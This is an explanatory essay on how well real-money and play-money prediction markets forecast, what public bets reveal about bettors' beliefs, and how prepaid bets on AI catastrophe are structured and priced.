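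Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz studied more cautious traders. If the value traders get from money grows with the logarithm of their wealth, as it did for the AI company's employee in the earlier example, they bet in proportion to their wealth and to the gap between their belief and the price. The price then settles at the average belief weighted by wealth. For example, if a trader with $900 puts the probability at 40% and another with $100 puts it at 90%, the price settles at 45 cents, although the unweighted average of their beliefs is 65%. At 45 cents the two traders' bets are equal, because 900 × 5 equals 100 × 45.

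Theory can't settle whether weighting beliefs by wealth makes the price more accurate or less.

### A football season with and without money

Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, compared TradeSports, where people bet real money, with NewsFutures, where they bet play money, during the 2003–04 American football season. For each of 208 games, the researchers recorded the last price on each site before noon on game day. They also entered both sets of prices in ProbabilityFootball, an online contest in which 1,947 people gave each team's chance of winning and earned points under a version of the quadratic rule. A forecast of 50% scored zero. A forecast of 90% earned 96 points if the team won and lost 224 if the other team won.

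| First 14 weeks | Real money | Play money | Average of contestants' forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability given to the losing team | 43.9% | 43.6% | 44.3% |
| Average points per game | 12.41 | 12.43 | 9.32 |

By the end of the 21-week season, the play-money market ranked sixth in the contest and the real-money market eighth, but their scores were so close that the difference in rank means little. The study could have missed a small advantage for either market. It would probably have detected a gap of about 3 points a game, since it detected the play-money market's lead of that size over the contestants' average forecast.

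Football is a favourable test for play money, though, because bookmakers publish odds on every game and NewsFutures traders could look at them for free. Prices on the two sites differed by 3.4 percentage points on average, so the traders weren't all copying the same odds, but the play-money market may still have benefited from real-money betting elsewhere. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues also point out that forecasters have little reason to hide what they think about football, apart from loyalty to a team, so the result is weak evidence on whether money makes people more honest. NewsFutures also offered some reward, since its richest traders could bid play money for prizes worth a few hundred dollars.

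### Films, shares and politics

E. S. Rosenbloom and William Notz followed with a broader comparison, which again found no significant difference on team sports. But real-money markets did better at predicting whether the Dow Jones share index would rise or fall each day, and on a small set of other events that included tennis, golf and politics. According to *Incentive and Accuracy Issues in Movie Prediction Markets* (Gruca, Berg and Cipriano, 2008), one of Rosenbloom and Notz's explanations is that good odds on such events are harder to find for free, so people who know something go where they can profit from it.

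Gruca and colleagues tested whether this held for the box-office takings of 19 films released between 1998 and 2007. The real-money forecasts came from the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small university exchange, and the play-money forecasts came from the Hollywood Stock Exchange, an online game. The average error was 41% with real money and 31% with play money, but the difference was not quite statistically significant.

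This was a weak test of what happens when people risk their own money. Iowa capped accounts at $500 and admitted only people connected to a university. In nine of the 19 markets, all the traders were business students who had to trade as coursework, using $5 or $10 from the organisers. Someone in Hollywood with inside knowledge of a film could not have traded on it there. On the night before *Tears of the Sun* opened, the contract for takings above $60 million cost 87 cents, and the contract that eventually paid out cost about 3 cents.

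*Real-money vs. play-money forecasting accuracy in online prediction markets* (Diemer and Poblete Lavanchy, 2010) compares real-money and play-money contracts on a single website, iPredict. Across 44,169 trades, play money was slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Among contracts on the same events, real money was significantly more accurate. The second comparison is more informative because the first mixes easy questions with hard ones. It is also the best evidence for real money in these studies, although the people who chose real-money contracts may already have been better forecasters.

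### Why might play money keep up?

Servan-Schreiber and colleagues suggest that two effects roughly cancel out. Real money gives people a stronger reason to look for information. But people with a lot of it may have inherited it or earned it through some other skill, and they can move the price whether or not they forecast well. In a play-money market, everyone starts with the same small sum and can gain influence only by predicting well. Some NewsFutures traders had multiplied their starting sum 20,000 times.

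If that is right, a play-money market should become more accurate as its best traders grow richer. Gruca and colleagues checked this on more than 560 films released between 1999 and 2002. The Hollywood Stock Exchange's average error was 37% in the first year, 30% in the second, 33% in the third and 36% in the fourth, so there was no lasting improvement. This doesn't support the idea, but it doesn't refute it either, because the game grew from about 350,000 registered players in 1999 to over a million by 2003, and the newcomers may have offset any gain from experience.

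Trading profits are also an imperfect guide to forecasting skill. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), a study of forecasting by AI language models, gives an example in which an event has a 60% chance and its contract costs 50 cents. Someone who believes the chance is 45% is closer to the truth than someone who believes it is 90%. But the first person sells and loses an average of 10 cents a contract, while the second buys and gains an average of 10 cents. People can therefore profit from exaggerating in the right direction, although the second person would lose money on average by buying at 80 cents.

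Servan-Schreiber still argues that stakes are unnecessary. *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, a column first published by Bloomberg Opinion on 8 July 2026, recalls the football study and concludes that "Money did not matter at all." Servan-Schreiber is not a neutral judge, having co-founded NewsFutures and launched another play-money market, Hypermind, in 2014. The column says that Hypermind was more accurate than two real-money markets on Brexit, Donald Trump's nomination and election in 2016, and Emmanuel Macron's election in 2017. Four events are a very small sample, and any market that was less confident in the favourites would have scored well on the first three. Hypermind also shares out about $5,000 a year among its traders in proportion to their play-money profits, so its record is evidence that people can forecast well without risking a loss, but not that they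 can do so without any reward.

### Markets against polls of forecasters

A prediction poll asks people for probabilities and combines them with a formula. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov et al., 2017) compared polls with markets in a forecasting tournament run for American intelligence agencies. More than 2,400 people were randomly assigned to a poll or a market and asked about 261 events over two years. Market traders competed for rank by earnings, and poll forecasters by Brier score, the squared error behind the quadratic rule. Neither group risked its own money.

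Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the poll forecasts in both years. But polls of people working in teams beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and adjusted the result for typical errors. Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* reports that the comparison left out the tournament's elite "superforecasters", so the polls' success did not depend on them.

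In the tournament's third year, the same research team, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned 535 volunteers to a market covering 113 questions, such as whether China would seize a disputed reef. Whenever volunteers placed an order, they also had to state the probability they gave the event. Those who took part in at least 25 questions received a $250 gift card, regardless of how well they did. The table shows the average Brier score for each way of producing a forecast. Lower is better, and always answering 50% would score 0.5.

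| Forecast | Average score |
|---|---|
| Market price | 0.227 |
| Simple average of stated probabilities | 0.283 |
| Most recent fifth of stated probabilities only | 0.249 |
| The same, with more weight for accurate people | 0.217 |
| The same, moved away from 50% | 0.210 |

Under this weighting, the most accurate person could count for up to 10,000 times as much as the least accurate. The last step turned an average of 70% into about 84%, on the reasoning that people who each hold different evidence should be more confident once they pool it. The final forecast was slightly more accurate than the market price, though the difference could be due to chance. An average of the two was significantly more accurate than the price alone, so people's answers must have contained information that their trades had not brought into the price.

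Most people's trades also agreed with what they said. Only 16% of orders would have lost money on average if the person's stated probability were right, and some of those came from people closing out a bet that had already paid off. But they could all see the market price before they answered, so a poll without a market might do worse.

Markets also need enough traders. In laboratory experiments, Healy and colleagues (2010) found that when traders were few and the information was complicated, a market did worse than a poll in which people revised their answers over several rounds.

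### The 2024 election

Recent large public markets offer far more data, but most of the comparisons are harder to interpret. In *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, Crane and Strumpf (2026) compared markets with poll-based statistical models over the last month of the 2024 American presidential campaign. On their scale, a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

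| Source | Score for the national race |
|---|---|
| Polymarket | 0.166 |
| Betfair | 0.176 |
| British bookmakers | 0.179 |
| Kalshi | 0.185 |
| PredictIt, limited to $850 per contract | 0.219 |
| Silver Bulletin (model) | 0.241 |
| FiveThirtyEight (model) | 0.252 |
| The Economist (model) | 0.252 |

Every market beat every model, but these scores all concern one event. Kalshi's average price for Trump was about 57 cents, and the models gave him a 50% or 51% chance. If Kamala Harris had narrowly won, Kalshi would have scored about 0.33 and the models would have scored better. The markets also did better in the seven closest states, but Trump won all of them on the same night, so they are not independent tests. In 19 Senate races, which were more varied, Kalshi scored 0.090 and FiveThirtyEight 0.094.

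In Crane and Strumpf's data on individual traders, people who made only one trade on Kalshi put 73% of their money on Harris and had the lowest returns. Some may have sincerely expected Harris to win, but it looks as if many were backing the candidate they liked, even with their own money at stake. Traders who made more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and the direction of their bets was unrelated to the politics of the area where they lived. A small group who traded for profit therefore largely set Kalshi's price. On PredictIt in 2016, where the cap kept such traders from betting heavily, registered Republicans put 58% of their shares on Trump and registered Democrats 36%.

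### Do the big platforms differ?

Average scores for each platform aren't directly comparable because the platforms don't ask the same questions. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) reports a study of the 2024 election in which PredictIt had the highest share of markets that predicted the correct outcome, ahead of Kalshi (78%) and Polymarket (67%). But when Crane and Strumpf compared PredictIt with Kalshi on the same contests and days, PredictIt scored slightly worse in two close states (0.193 against 0.182) and about the same in two Senate races.

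In mid-2025 an independent analyst known as wasabipesto reported in *Calibration City* on 931 markets matched across Kalshi, Polymarket, Manifold and Metaculus. Manifold's traders use play money, and Metaculus collects probabilities without any trading. Kalshi led by a few percent overall, and both Kalshi and Polymarket were good at sports, but Metaculus was best at science. Real money therefore does not seem essential to accurate forecasting, since Metaculus would otherwise have trailed on every topic.

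*Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) uses scores from the same project to compare Hypermind with the two real-money platforms. The figures show how much the comparison depends on the choice of questions.

| Topic | Polymarket | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
| Elections and geopolitics | 0.163 | 0.161 |
| Economy | 0.125 | 0.073 |
| Science, technology and health | 0.103 | 0.192 |
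| Sports | 0.252 | 0.336 |
| All, with each platform's own mix of topics | 0.165 | 0.199 |
| All, with Hypermind's mix of topics | 0.155 | 0.151 |

Kalshi does slightly better than Polymarket when both have the same mix of topics, though Polymarket looks clearly better without that adjustment. Hypermind scored 0.119, but Servan-Schreiber concludes only that it is in the same range as the other two, because its questions differed in wording, dates and length as well as topic. Even two questions about the economy can differ greatly in difficulty if one is about next week's interest rate and the other is about a recession next year.

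Timing can distort a comparison in the same way. The scores in the table were taken halfway through each market, which might be three days before the question resolved on one platform and six months before on another. A fair comparison would use forecasts made on identical questions at the same time, and Servan-Schreiber acknowledges that such data are not available for Hypermind.

Trading volume seems to matter less for accuracy than the platforms' advertising suggests. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* (2026), written by a former chief technology officer of Metaculus who now runs an AI forecasting company, examined 6,797 Kalshi and Polymarket markets on potentially useful subjects. Higher volume was associated with greater accuracy in markets lasting 90 days or more, about a quarter of the total, but there was no significant relationship in shorter ones. *Decomposing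 Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found that the typical Polymarket market had roughly eight times the volume of the typical Kalshi market in comparable subject areas. If volume mattered a great deal, Polymarket should be clearly more accurate than Kalshi on matched questions, but it isn't.

The evidence doesn't show how much of the differences comes from questions, timing or volume. Asterisk found too few shared questions to compare the real-money platforms with Manifold and Metaculus. But changing the mix of topics reversed the ranking of Polymarket and Kalshi, so small gaps between overall averages deserve little attention.

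### Money, people or method?

The comparisons also differ in what they hold constant.

| Comparison | Money | People | Way of combining forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TradeSports and NewsFutures | Different | Different | Same |
| iPredict, same events | Different | Possibly different | Same |
| Atanasov and colleagues' market and polls | Same | Similar, by random assignment | Different |
| Orders and stated probabilities of 535 volunteers | Same | Same | Different |
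| Kalshi and election models | Different | Different | Different |

The cleanest experiments compare ways of combining forecasts. In the one with 535 volunteers, a better formula cut the score (lower is better) from 0.283 to 0.210 without changing anyone's forecasts or earnings. The football study found no improvement from real money. So when a real-money market beats an ordinary survey, the stakes may explain little of the difference.

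Isolating the effect of money would require randomly giving half of a group of traders real stakes and the other half play money, then having both halves trade the same contracts on the same software. None of these studies did that. Even that experiment would miss the sorting that happens when people can choose whether to bet. Someone who only wants a good forecast doesn't need to know whether money improved the traders or just selected better ones, but the difference matters when judging whether having to bet would improve a particular AI researcher's estimate.

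Money doesn't always attract people to the most useful questions. Wolfers, who co-wrote the football study, is still convinced that markets can beat polls and pundits. But in *I Championed Prediction Markets. Look What They've Become* (2026), published in his newsletter Platypus Economics, he complains that roughly 90% of the money on Kalshi and Polymarket is bet on sports.

### Distant and unlikely events

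Prices are hardest to trust when the event is far off or improbable, partly because traders have to leave their money with the exchange until the outcome is known. Suppose a contract pays $1 if something happens within ten years, and a safe investment earns 4% a year, or 48% over the decade. A trader who is certain the event won't happen can sell the contract at 5 cents, which means putting up 95 cents to collect $1 in ten years, a profit of about 5%. Even at a price of 30 cents the profit would be only 43%, so the trader would do better to buy the safe investment than to sell the contract and push its price down.

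Buyers also forgo interest. Together, a buyer and a seller put up $1 that could have grown to $1.48 over ten years. Both can expect to do better by betting than by earning interest only if the buyer's probability exceeds the seller's by at least 48 percentage points. On a one-year contract, a gap of 4 points is enough. Few people disagree by 48 points, so most of those who trade a ten-year contract will have extreme views, enjoy betting, or plan to sell before it ends. When the price is low, the seller puts up most of the dollar and loses most of the interest, so a low price that is still too high may go uncorrected for years. An exchange can remove this problem by paying a market rate of interest on the money it holds.

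Interest can't be the only difficulty. Atanasov and colleagues found that polls had their biggest advantage over the market at the start of long questions, even though their traders had no real money tied up. Those traders did have limited budgets, and may have preferred questions that would pay off sooner.

Fees matter most when a probability is close to 0% or 100%. Suppose an event has a 1% chance, a contract that pays $1 if it happens costs 2 cents, and the exchange charges a seller 1 cent. The seller expects to gain 1 cent before the fee and nothing after it, so the price can stay at twice the true probability. On an event with a 50% chance, an error of 1 cent would hardly matter. Crane and Strumpf explain that in 2020, PredictIt's fees and limits on bets kept the prices of near-certain contracts below $1. An observer could easily have mistaken the gap for doubt about the result.

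Unlikely events also tend to attract few traders until they are in the news. Kalshi's weekly markets on COVID-19 cases and vaccinations drew an average of only $8,000 each, according to Asterisk. A week before the Omicron variant arrived, one of them gave a 3% chance that German cases would pass a certain level, which they then did. A single surprise doesn't prove that 3% was wrong, but Asterisk counts several big misses in these markets. Thin trading also seems to have hurt Kalshi's forecasts for the House of Representatives in 2024. Traders bet only $236,000 on 24 districts over six days, and FiveThirtyEight's model scored 0.192 to the market's 0.241, where lower is better. People may also stay away because they fear that the other side knows more. Wolfers gives the example of a White House teleprompter operator who made about $100,000 on Kalshi by betting on what the president would say.

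The platforms' good overall records don't show that their lowest prices are reliable. Servan-Schreiber reports that across 347,373 Kalshi markets, events happened as often as their prices implied, to within 2 percentage points on average. But 88% of those markets were priced between 45 and 50 cents at their midpoint, and the analysis grouped prices into 5-cent bands, so events priced at 1 cent were counted together with events priced at 4 cents.

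Checking the lowest prices properly would take many hundreds of events, because a 1% chance is hard to tell from a 2% chance. If an exchange listed 100 unrelated events at 1 cent each and the prices were right, there would be a 37% chance that none of them happened. If the true chance of each was 2%, there would still be a 13% chance that none did. If each contract ran for ten years, the check would take at least that long.

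## What does a bet tell other people about what the bettor believes?

A market price combines the bets of many people, most of them anonymous. When two named people bet in public, the audience can try to work out what each of them believes.

Shortly before the 2012 American presidential election, Nate Silver's statistical model made Barack Obama the clear favourite, and Silver challenged a critic to a bet. The public editor of the New York Times, which ran Silver's blog, thought this inappropriate for someone readers saw as a Times journalist. The economist Alex Tabarrok defended Silver in *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012), on the blog Marginal Revolution, arguing that a bet costs people more if they don't believe what they are saying.

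In *Could Gambling Save Science* (1990), the economist Robin Hanson complained that universities reward people for being popular and telling a good story, and proposed markets in which scientists would bet on disputed questions. Bryan Caplan, who has bet publicly on politics and economics since 2007, follows a "Bettor's Oath" to bet on, refine or retract his public statements. In *The Silence of the Bets* (Bet On It), he argues that if everyone expected this of each other, frivolous people would keep quiet and serious ones could hear each other.

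Their case relies on four premises:

- People who don't believe a claim expect to lose money by betting on it.
- That loss is larger than anything else they gain from the bet.
- People who do believe the claim will usually agree to bet.
- People who keep winning bets have better judgment than those who lose or won't bet.

### What an accepted bet shows

If bettors care only about money, anyone who accepts a bet must think their chance of winning is higher than the odds require, but they may still expect to lose. In 2014 Caplan and Tabarrok bet the economist Yoram Bauman that average global temperatures in 2015–2029 would be no more than 0.05°C above the average for the previous 15 years. Caplan put up $333.33 and Tabarrok $200, each against $1,000 from Bauman. They have almost certainly lost. According to Standup Economist's *2026 update on my global warming traffic light bet* (2026), the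 last four years would have to be 1.24°C cooler on average than the first 11 for them to win. But Caplan needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even, and Tabarrok 17%, so both could have accepted while thinking that Bauman was probably right.

Sometimes an accepted bet shows nothing about belief. In *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* (2013), the economics blogger Noah Smith described taking 50-to-1 odds from Brad DeLong on an inflation bet and giving Patrick Chovanec 25-to-1 odds on the same bet. If the smaller stake was $1 each time, Smith would make $25 if the unlikely outcome happened and break even if it didn't. Anyone who knew about only one of the bets would have drawn the wrong conclusion about his beliefs.

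Tabarrok's plan for Silver has a similar flaw. Tabarrok suggested tossing a coin to decide which side Silver took, at the odds implied by the model, so that the bet wouldn't make Silver want Obama to win. But with a coin toss, Silver would expect to break even whatever he believed, because any advantage on one side would be an equal disadvantage on the other. If he cared only about average winnings, he would have no reason to name honest odds. Letting the critic choose a side after Silver had named the odds would be a better test, since the critic could exploit wrong odds.

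The size of the stake matters too. A commentator who privately gives a claim a 20% chance loses $60 on average by betting $100 on it at even odds, but still comes out ahead if the attention from the bet is worth more than $60 to them. Hanson wanted people to bet amounts "commensurate with their wealth and the fuss they are making", but one of the early bets listed in Caplan (2016) was for $20. When a reader of Econlib (2016) called such sums trivial, another replied that the real penalty for losing is public humiliation. A third pointed out that Caplan's oath forbids the winner to shame the loser.

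Tabarrok's co-blogger, Tyler Cowen, argued in 2013 that people make small bets to express themselves, much as they support a sports team. Tabarrok replied in Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs* (2013) that even small bets make people more careful and precise, partly because vague critics have to make a specific claim to agree on terms. Both could be right, since people who bet to express themselves still have to agree on terms.

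### A million dollars on bitcoin

Even a large stake can be worth losing if the bet brings enough publicity. In March 2023, during a banking crisis, a pseudonymous Twitter user called James Medlock offered to bet anyone $1 million that the United States would not enter hyperinflation. Medlock later told Quartz that the offer was a joke, since $1 million wouldn't be worth much after hyperinflation. Balaji Srinivasan, a former chief technology officer of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, accepted but changed the terms. In a tweet reproduced by Flux, he proposed staking $1 million against one bitcoin, then worth about $26,000, over 90 days. He would win if a bitcoin reached $1 million.

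Srinivasan staked $1 million to win a bitcoin that would then be worth about $1 million, so he needed at least a 50% chance of winning to break even on average. Yet CryptoSlate's *Balaji Srinivasan doubles down on his $1M Bitcoin bet* reports that he put the chance of a crisis in government-issued money in the coming months at 10%. If his chance of winning was also 10%, he would lose $800,000 on average.

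Even someone certain that bitcoin would reach $1 million had no financial reason to make this bet. The technology writer Molly White points out that such a person would do better to buy bitcoin. For $1 million, Srinivasan could have bought about 38 bitcoins. They would have been worth $38 million if he was right, and he would still have owned them if he was wrong.

Srinivasan conceded on 2 May, more than a month early. According to Bloomberg Law's *Former Coinbase Official Closes Out $1 Million Bitcoin Bet Early* (2023), he said he had paid Medlock $500,000 and given $1 million to two organisations, including one that supports bitcoin's developers. (Quartz gives the same total of $1.5 million, but reports that Medlock won $1 million and gave half of it to charity.) CoinDesk (2023) had reported in March that Srinivasan admitted it was not a "money-making bet". After conceding, he described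 it as "a provably costly signal" that something was wrong with the economy.

Srinivasan's costly bet showed how much he wanted people to listen, but it gave them about as much reason to believe him as spending the money on advertising would have. White thinks he was trying to push up the price of bitcoin, of which he owned a lot. Someone with 10,000 bitcoins would recover $1.5 million if the publicity raised the price by $150. He may also have been sincerely alarmed, since a person who sees a 10% chance of economic collapse might well pay to warn others.

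### What a refusal shows

In *What a Bet Shows* (Bet On It), Caplan advises readers to stop following pundits who refuse to bet. But people who mean what they say can have good reasons to refuse.

People who refuse to bet may dislike risk. Hanson finds it hard to believe that anyone with strong opinions can't afford to risk $10 a year. That's fair, but a bet that small is hardly worth arranging. Someone who is 60% sure of winning an even $10 bet expects to gain only $2, and has to agree on the terms and perhaps wait years for the result. A larger stake makes the bet worth the trouble but also increases the risk. Caplan himself turned down Bauman's offer to double the stakes every year until one of them gave in. After ten doublings, his $333 stake would have grown to about $341,000, so his refusal is weak evidence of his views on the climate.

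People may also refuse a bet because they doubt that the other person will pay. Someone who is 55% sure of winning an even bet, but sees a one-in-five chance that the other person won't pay if they lose, expects to lose slightly by accepting. Others refuse because they have moral objections to gambling or an employer who disapproves, and some are only thinking aloud. Cowen fears that a duty to bet would become a "tax upon ideas", in a passage that Caplan quotes on Econlib. Hanson accepts part of this, and would challenge people to bet only if they present a claim as fact, not if they offer it as something to think about.

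Refusing a bet is stronger evidence of insincerity when sincere people usually accept bets. Suppose that half of the people who make bold claims are sincere, and that 10% of the sincere ones would accept a bet, compared with 2% of the others. An acceptance then raises the chance that a speaker is sincere from 50% to 83%, but a refusal lowers it only to 48%. If 80% of sincere people would accept, a refusal would lower it to 17%. Caplan's advice would therefore make more sense if serious people usually bet, as he wants, than it does today.

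### Why is the other person willing to bet?

Hanson also thinks it is wise to refuse when a stranger offers a bet on an odd subject that looks impossible to lose, because the stranger probably knows something. *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (Milgrom and Stokey, 1982) shows how far this suspicion can go.

Their example works equally well with a product launch. Suppose Anna and Ben are considering an even $1 bet, which Anna wins if a product launches on time and Ben wins if it is late. The company gives every project a rating from 1 to 5, and both of them know how 100 similar projects turned out:

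| Rating | On time | Late |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 15 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 15 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 |

Each has a contact at the company who reveals only part of the rating. Anna can learn whether it is 1 or 2, 3 or 4, or 5. Ben can learn whether it is 1, 2 or 3, or 4 or 5. The actual rating is 3, so Anna knows it is 3 or 4. Of the 30 projects with those ratings, 20 were on time, so she thinks she has a two-thirds chance of winning. Ben knows it is 2 or 3, and 20 of those 30 projects were late, so he thinks the same about his own chances. Both are keen to bet until they consider why the other is willing:

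1. If the rating were 1, Ben would know it and refuse, because only 5 of those 25 projects were late.
2. So if Anna knew the rating was 1 or 2 and Ben still accepted, it would have to be 2. Only 5 of those 20 projects were on time, so Anna would refuse whenever she knew it was 1 or 2.
3. By the same reasoning, Ben would refuse whenever he knew it was 4 or 5.
4. Anna actually knows that the rating is 3 or 4. If Ben accepts, it can't be 4, so it must be 3, and half of those projects were on time.

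Anna and Ben each now have an even chance of winning, down from two-thirds. Neither expects to gain, so both will refuse the bet if they dislike risk even slightly.

Milgrom and Stokey prove that the same thing happens whenever people dislike risk, have no other reason to trade (such as insurance), agree on how to interpret evidence, and all know that everyone finds the deal acceptable, that everyone knows this, and so on. The economist Milton Harris called this the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian's remark that he would never join a club that would have him as a member.

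People do bet, so at least one of these conditions must often fail. Some people enjoy betting or want to hedge. Others have seen the same evidence but disagree about what it means, as is probably the case in most bets between pundits who have already published their arguments. Many people also don't think through all the steps. Anna might notice that Ben would be tempted to bet whether the rating was 3 or 4, conclude that she can learn nothing from his acceptance, and go ahead. So an onlooker can't assume that either bettor has asked why the other is so confident.

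### Betting on a secret

A bet lets people act on information they can't or won't disclose. Hanson imagines a laboratory that spends $300,000 secretly measuring the mass of the neutrino, a subatomic particle. The market price implies a 4% chance that the mass is above a certain level, but the laboratory's result puts that chance at no more than 0.1%. The laboratory bets against a high mass, which lowers the price to 2.5%. It then publishes the result, waits for the price to fall to 0.7%, and sells its bets for a gain of $400,000. Before publication, other traders could see that somebody was betting against a high mass, but they couldn't see the reason.

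An employee of an AI company might similarly know about an unreleased product but be bound by a confidentiality agreement. The employee could show confidence without giving the details by offering to bet friends $1,000 at even odds that the company will announce something important this year, although the agreement may forbid even that. If the friends reason like Anna and Ben, they will refuse the bet but raise their own estimates of how likely an announcement is.

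However, an offer to bet costs nothing if nobody accepts it, so an employee who expects everyone to refuse can make the offer without believing the claim. Onlookers should take the offer more seriously if a stranger could accept it immediately and a third party already holds the money.

Even a sincere offer to bet doesn't show whether the bettor's confidence is justified. An engineer who has seen test results and someone who has misread a rumour may offer the same odds, and raising the stake won't distinguish them if they are equally confident. Suppose the public gives an event a 20% chance. If half of the people who offer to bet that it will happen have good information and are right 90% of the time, while the rest are right 20% of the time, an offer should raise an onlooker's estimate to 55%. If only one in ten has good information, it should raise the estimate to 27%. The onlooker has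 to judge that proportion from something other than the bet.

### Winning 23 bets out of 23

After many bets, an audience can start to tell the engineer from the crank without knowing what either of them knows. Hanson's example is Piers Corbyn, a London astrophysicist who couldn't interest academic meteorologists in his theory of long-term weather cycles. Corbyn bet against a bookmaker that used odds from the British weather service, and over six months he won 80% of about 25 bets a month. Hanson put the chance of doing this by luck between 1 in 200 and 1 in 10²⁰, depending on how independent the bets were, since one unusually cold month could settle many of them at once.

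Caplan agrees that a single bet shows little, and compares a betting record to a tennis ranking. He had won 23 out of 23 bets, mostly at even odds, when the Columbia statistics blog discussed his record in *Bets as forecasts, bets as probability assessment*. If each bet had been a coin flip, the chance of winning them all would have been about 1 in 8 million. But unlike a tennis player, Caplan can choose to compete only when he is nearly sure to win. The post attributes his success to good judgment about which bets to take, since people come to him with strong, unrealistic opinions. If he had a 97% chance of winning each bet, he would have about a 50% chance of a perfect record.

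Recognising a 97% chance when someone offers even odds takes some skill, so Caplan's record is somewhat informative. It suggests that people who disagree with him strongly enough to bet are usually wrong. It is weaker evidence about critics who didn't bet, and Caplan complained in a tweet quoted by Econlib (2013) that "getting wrong people to bet is like pulling teeth". One commenter on the statistics blog pointed out that Caplan has never said how many bets he turned down. Forecasters who all have to answer the same questions, as in the tournaments run for American intelligence agencies, can't improve their records by choosing which questions to answer.

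A good betting record on one subject may not carry over to another. Bryan Caplan had won 24 bets in a row when he accepted a challenge from Matthew Barnett (*GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*) and bet that no AI would get A grades on five out of six of his economics exams by January 2029. ChatGPT had just got a D on one of them. Three months later, GPT-4 got an A on the same exam, as Caplan reported in Bet On It's *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*.

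## Can people bet on AI catastrophe, and what do such bets reveal?

Caplan and Barnett could both expect to be alive when their bet on exam grades ended. Six years before making that bet, Caplan made a stranger one with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer who has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity. Caplan sent Yudkowsky $100 in January 2017. If AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation.

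In a prepaid bet like this one, the optimist pays the pessimist first, while the pessimist can still spend the money, and the pessimist repays a larger sum if the world survives.

### Where the idea came from

Yudkowsky described a version of the bet in 2007. Suppose one person expects gold to become worthless in 2020 and another expects it in 2030. The person who expects 2030 could pay the other an ounce of gold a year from 2010 to 2020, and the other would then pay back two ounces a year until 2030. Yudkowsky hoped that a market in such contracts would give an estimate of when AI would make gold worthless, whether by bringing disaster or paradise.

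Hanson replied that the market would only reveal interest rates. The terms on which people swap money now for money later depend both on how much they want money now and on whether they expect to have to repay it, and the two are very hard to separate. Yudkowsky argued back at the time but later wrote, in a comment addressed to his past self, that Hanson was right.

The economist Garett Jones (2012) proposed much the same contract and called it "uninsurance". The pessimist collects a premium, as an insurer does, but pays out if things go well rather than badly. Jones thought that someone who received $1 today might promise $2 in a dozen years if they could put up collateral, and perhaps $4 if they couldn't. If $2 is a fair return when repayment is certain, an optimist who asks for $4 is allowing for a 50% chance of not being repaid.

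### Three bets

| Bet | Paid in advance | Due if the world survives | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 | 1 January 2030 |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 | January 2028 |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 | 1 January 2030 |

All the repayments rise with inflation. Under the 2017 terms, which Caplan (2017) published in full, the world has not ended if "biological humans" are still on the surface of the Earth. If AI killed 99% of people, Yudkowsky would still owe Caplan $200. The terms also cover what happens if either man dies or the inflation index becomes unreliable. Yudkowsky wanted the bet to cover only a world ended by AI that nobody controls. Caplan would have been happy to include every other cause at the same odds, since he couldn't collect if the world ended for any reason.

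Vasco Grilo made the largest of the three bets to raise money to help chickens. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (2024), he explains that 78% of his past donations had gone to a fund that mainly supports AI safety, but that he now thought animal welfare a better cause. Greg Colbourn, an investor, thought artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work) was at most five years away and about 90% likely to lead to doom. Grilo put the risk of human extinction at one in ten million a year. Grilo's €10,000 went directly to PauseAI, a group Colbourn supports that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, he or they must send €20,000 to Grilo or an organisation Grilo chooses, probably an animal charity.

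Colbourn made a smaller agreement in March 2025 with a donor who writes as bruce. According to *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers* (bruce, 2025), bruce gave $5,000 to PauseAI's American branch. Colbourn promised to pay $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, each only if more than a billion people were alive at the time. Unlike Yudkowsky, he would owe nothing after a catastrophe that killed nine people in ten.

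The third bet in the table followed in 2026. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) writes that nobody but Yudkowsky had tried to make such a bet with him until Colbourn accepted. Colbourn, however, wrote in 2024 that he had tried to interest Caplan without success.

### How sure must the pessimist be?

Suppose the optimist pays $1 now and the pessimist must repay *k* dollars after *T* years if the world survives, with inflation already taken into account. Let *p* be the chance the pessimist gives to the world ending first. People usually value a dollar now more than a dollar later, and *d* is the yearly rate at which the pessimist discounts later money. The repayment is then worth *k*/(1 + *d*)^*T* in today's money, and the pessimist expects to make it with probability 1 − *p*. The bet is worth taking if

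(1 − *p*) × *k*/(1 + *d*)^*T* is less than 1,

which is the same as saying that

*p* is greater than 1 − (1 + *d*)^*T*/*k*.

The table gives this break-even belief for the three bets. The last column is the discount rate at which it falls to zero.

| Bet | No discounting | 3% a year | 5.5% a year | Break-even is zero at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky | 50% | 27% | 0% | 5.5% |
| Grilo and Colbourn | 50% | 44% | 39% | 21% |
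| Caplan and Colbourn | 50% | 44% | 39% | about 20% |

Someone who discounts money at 5.5% a year could have taken Yudkowsky's side of the 2017 bet while believing that AI was harmless, so an observer who doesn't know a bettor's discount rate can conclude very little from it. Colbourn's bets are more demanding because he has to repay double the money in under four years. Still, if he could earn more than 21% a year after inflation on the money, he would profit even if he were certain to repay it.

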